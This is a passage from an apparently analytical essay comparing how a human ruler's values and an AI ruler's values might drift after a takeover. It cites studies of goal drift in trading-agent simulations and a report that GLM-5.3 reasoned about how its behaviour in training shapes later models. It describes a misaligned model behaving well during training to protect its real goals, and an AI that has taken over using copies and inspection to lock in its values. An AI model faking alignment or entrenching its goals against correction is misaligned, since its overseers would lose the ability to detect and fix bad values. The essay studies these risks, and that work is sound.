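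Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad that they didn't fix our values. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson says reasoning had little to do with how values changed, which makes it less likely that Aristotle would agree.

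The same test applies to a ruler, with his earlier self in place of the Greeks. His drift is just as much of a loss even if humanity might have drifted as far without him. But that possibility does make the alternative to his rule less valuable.

### Whether AIs drift too

The model so far treats A as fixed, but AI systems also change. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving language models a goal, then putting them in simulated trading environments that pushed them toward a competing one. In some tests, the agent first had to pursue another goal as a means to its own. For example, an agent whose ultimate goal was to cut emissions might have to make money first, and might then continue to do so. The researchers measured how far each agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline.

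All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more during long tasks that forced them to adapt and when the environment put pressure on them. More capable agents differed greatly from less capable ones in how well they kept to their goals. Arike and colleagues also found signs that one cause of drift was agents copying their own past behavior. As the record of an agent's earlier actions grew longer, the agent increasingly repeated the patterns in it, whether or not this still served the goal.

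A follow-up by other researchers, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), used the same trading environment with newer models. These models mostly resisted the pressure, but many drifted when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted. An AI government in which thousands of agents hand work to one another might therefore go wrong even if every new agent started with the right goal.

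None of this shows a change in the models' intrinsic values. The agents departed from a written goal they had been given, within a single task, and a new copy of the model would begin the next task unaffected. Their drift is more like that of an official who slips into bad habits during a long posting than that of a ruler who has stopped caring about the hungry.

Training can change a model's lasting dispositions, and at least one model sometimes takes this into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research report that they found such reasoning by accident while reading transcripts of routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The tests didn't mention training or future models, but the model occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it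 more common later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future.

In these examples GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals that its developers wanted it to have. A misaligned model could reason the same way and behave well during training so that training would not change its real goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from the model's elaborate reasoning, during training, about how to earn reward. They report that it occurs occasionally, and a model that reasons about preserving its goals may not succeed. But this reasoning is a practical example of Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals, and no human ruler has had comparable reason to think about doing so.

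Changes between generations of AI may matter more than changes within one. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its rules for model behaviour to apply up to three months ahead, but argues that these rules may still shape much later models because behaviour tends to carry over. A misaligned AI in power would face the same uncertainty about what carries over to its successors. It would want to build more capable ones, and would have to make sure they shared its goals.

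Let t be the chance that the AI keeps its original goals until the resources are committed, and suppose that a drifted AI is worth the same as a drifted ruler. The lead of human rule is then

s(H − U) − t(A − U)

With H at 0.4, U at 0.1 and A at 0.2, human rule's lead over AI rule is 0.3s − 0.1t. If the ruler and the AI are equally likely to drift, human rule stays ahead because the ruler started with better values. The AI is ahead only if it is more than three times as likely as the ruler to keep its values. Evidence that AIs drift therefore helps the case for human rule here, but only because A is above U, which means drift makes the AI worse. If A were below U, drift would improve the AI, and the same evidence would weaken the case for human rule.

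### Minds that people can copy and inspect

An AI's values are easier to preserve than a biological ruler's. Its developers can save a copy at any stage and compare its answers with the current version's in thousands of invented situations. They can also study what causes its values to change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. A biographer may suspect that flattery made a dictator cruel, but can't test this by rerunning his reign without the flatterers.

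One commenter on Davidson's essay discussed whether a model like Claude could serve as a guardian of humanity for a fixed term. The commenter thought it a big advantage that people could appoint a mind that doesn't change, so holding power would not corrupt it. But they did not trust an AI that kept learning or improving itself to stay trustworthy over a long period.

Whoever controls the files has these advantages. Before a takeover, the developers control them and may be able to detect and correct bad values. Afterwards, the AI controls them and could use the same methods to keep its bad values from changing. Inspection therefore makes an AI takeover less likely and might raise A by catching the worst AIs first, but it does not protect people from an AI that has already taken over.

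Uploading would give a ruler most of the same means, since he too could save, test and reset copies of himself. His internal workings might be harder to study, because tools built for artificial networks may not work on a model of a brain. But he could compare copies without understanding how they work, and with enough hardware he could compare as many as he liked.

Whether an uploaded ruler's values lasted would then depend much more on whether he wanted them to, and the same would be true of the AI. Committing to preserve their values would have drawbacks for both. A language model can stay the same while people use it because it needn't store what it learns in its network, but an AI that governed for centuries would have to learn about a world its training never covered. It could keep its network frozen and rely on ever longer notes, but it might then drift as the trading agents did, by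 copying the pattern of its own past actions. Or it could update its network as it learned, but like the uploaded ruler, it would then have to work out which of the resulting changes it ought to undo.
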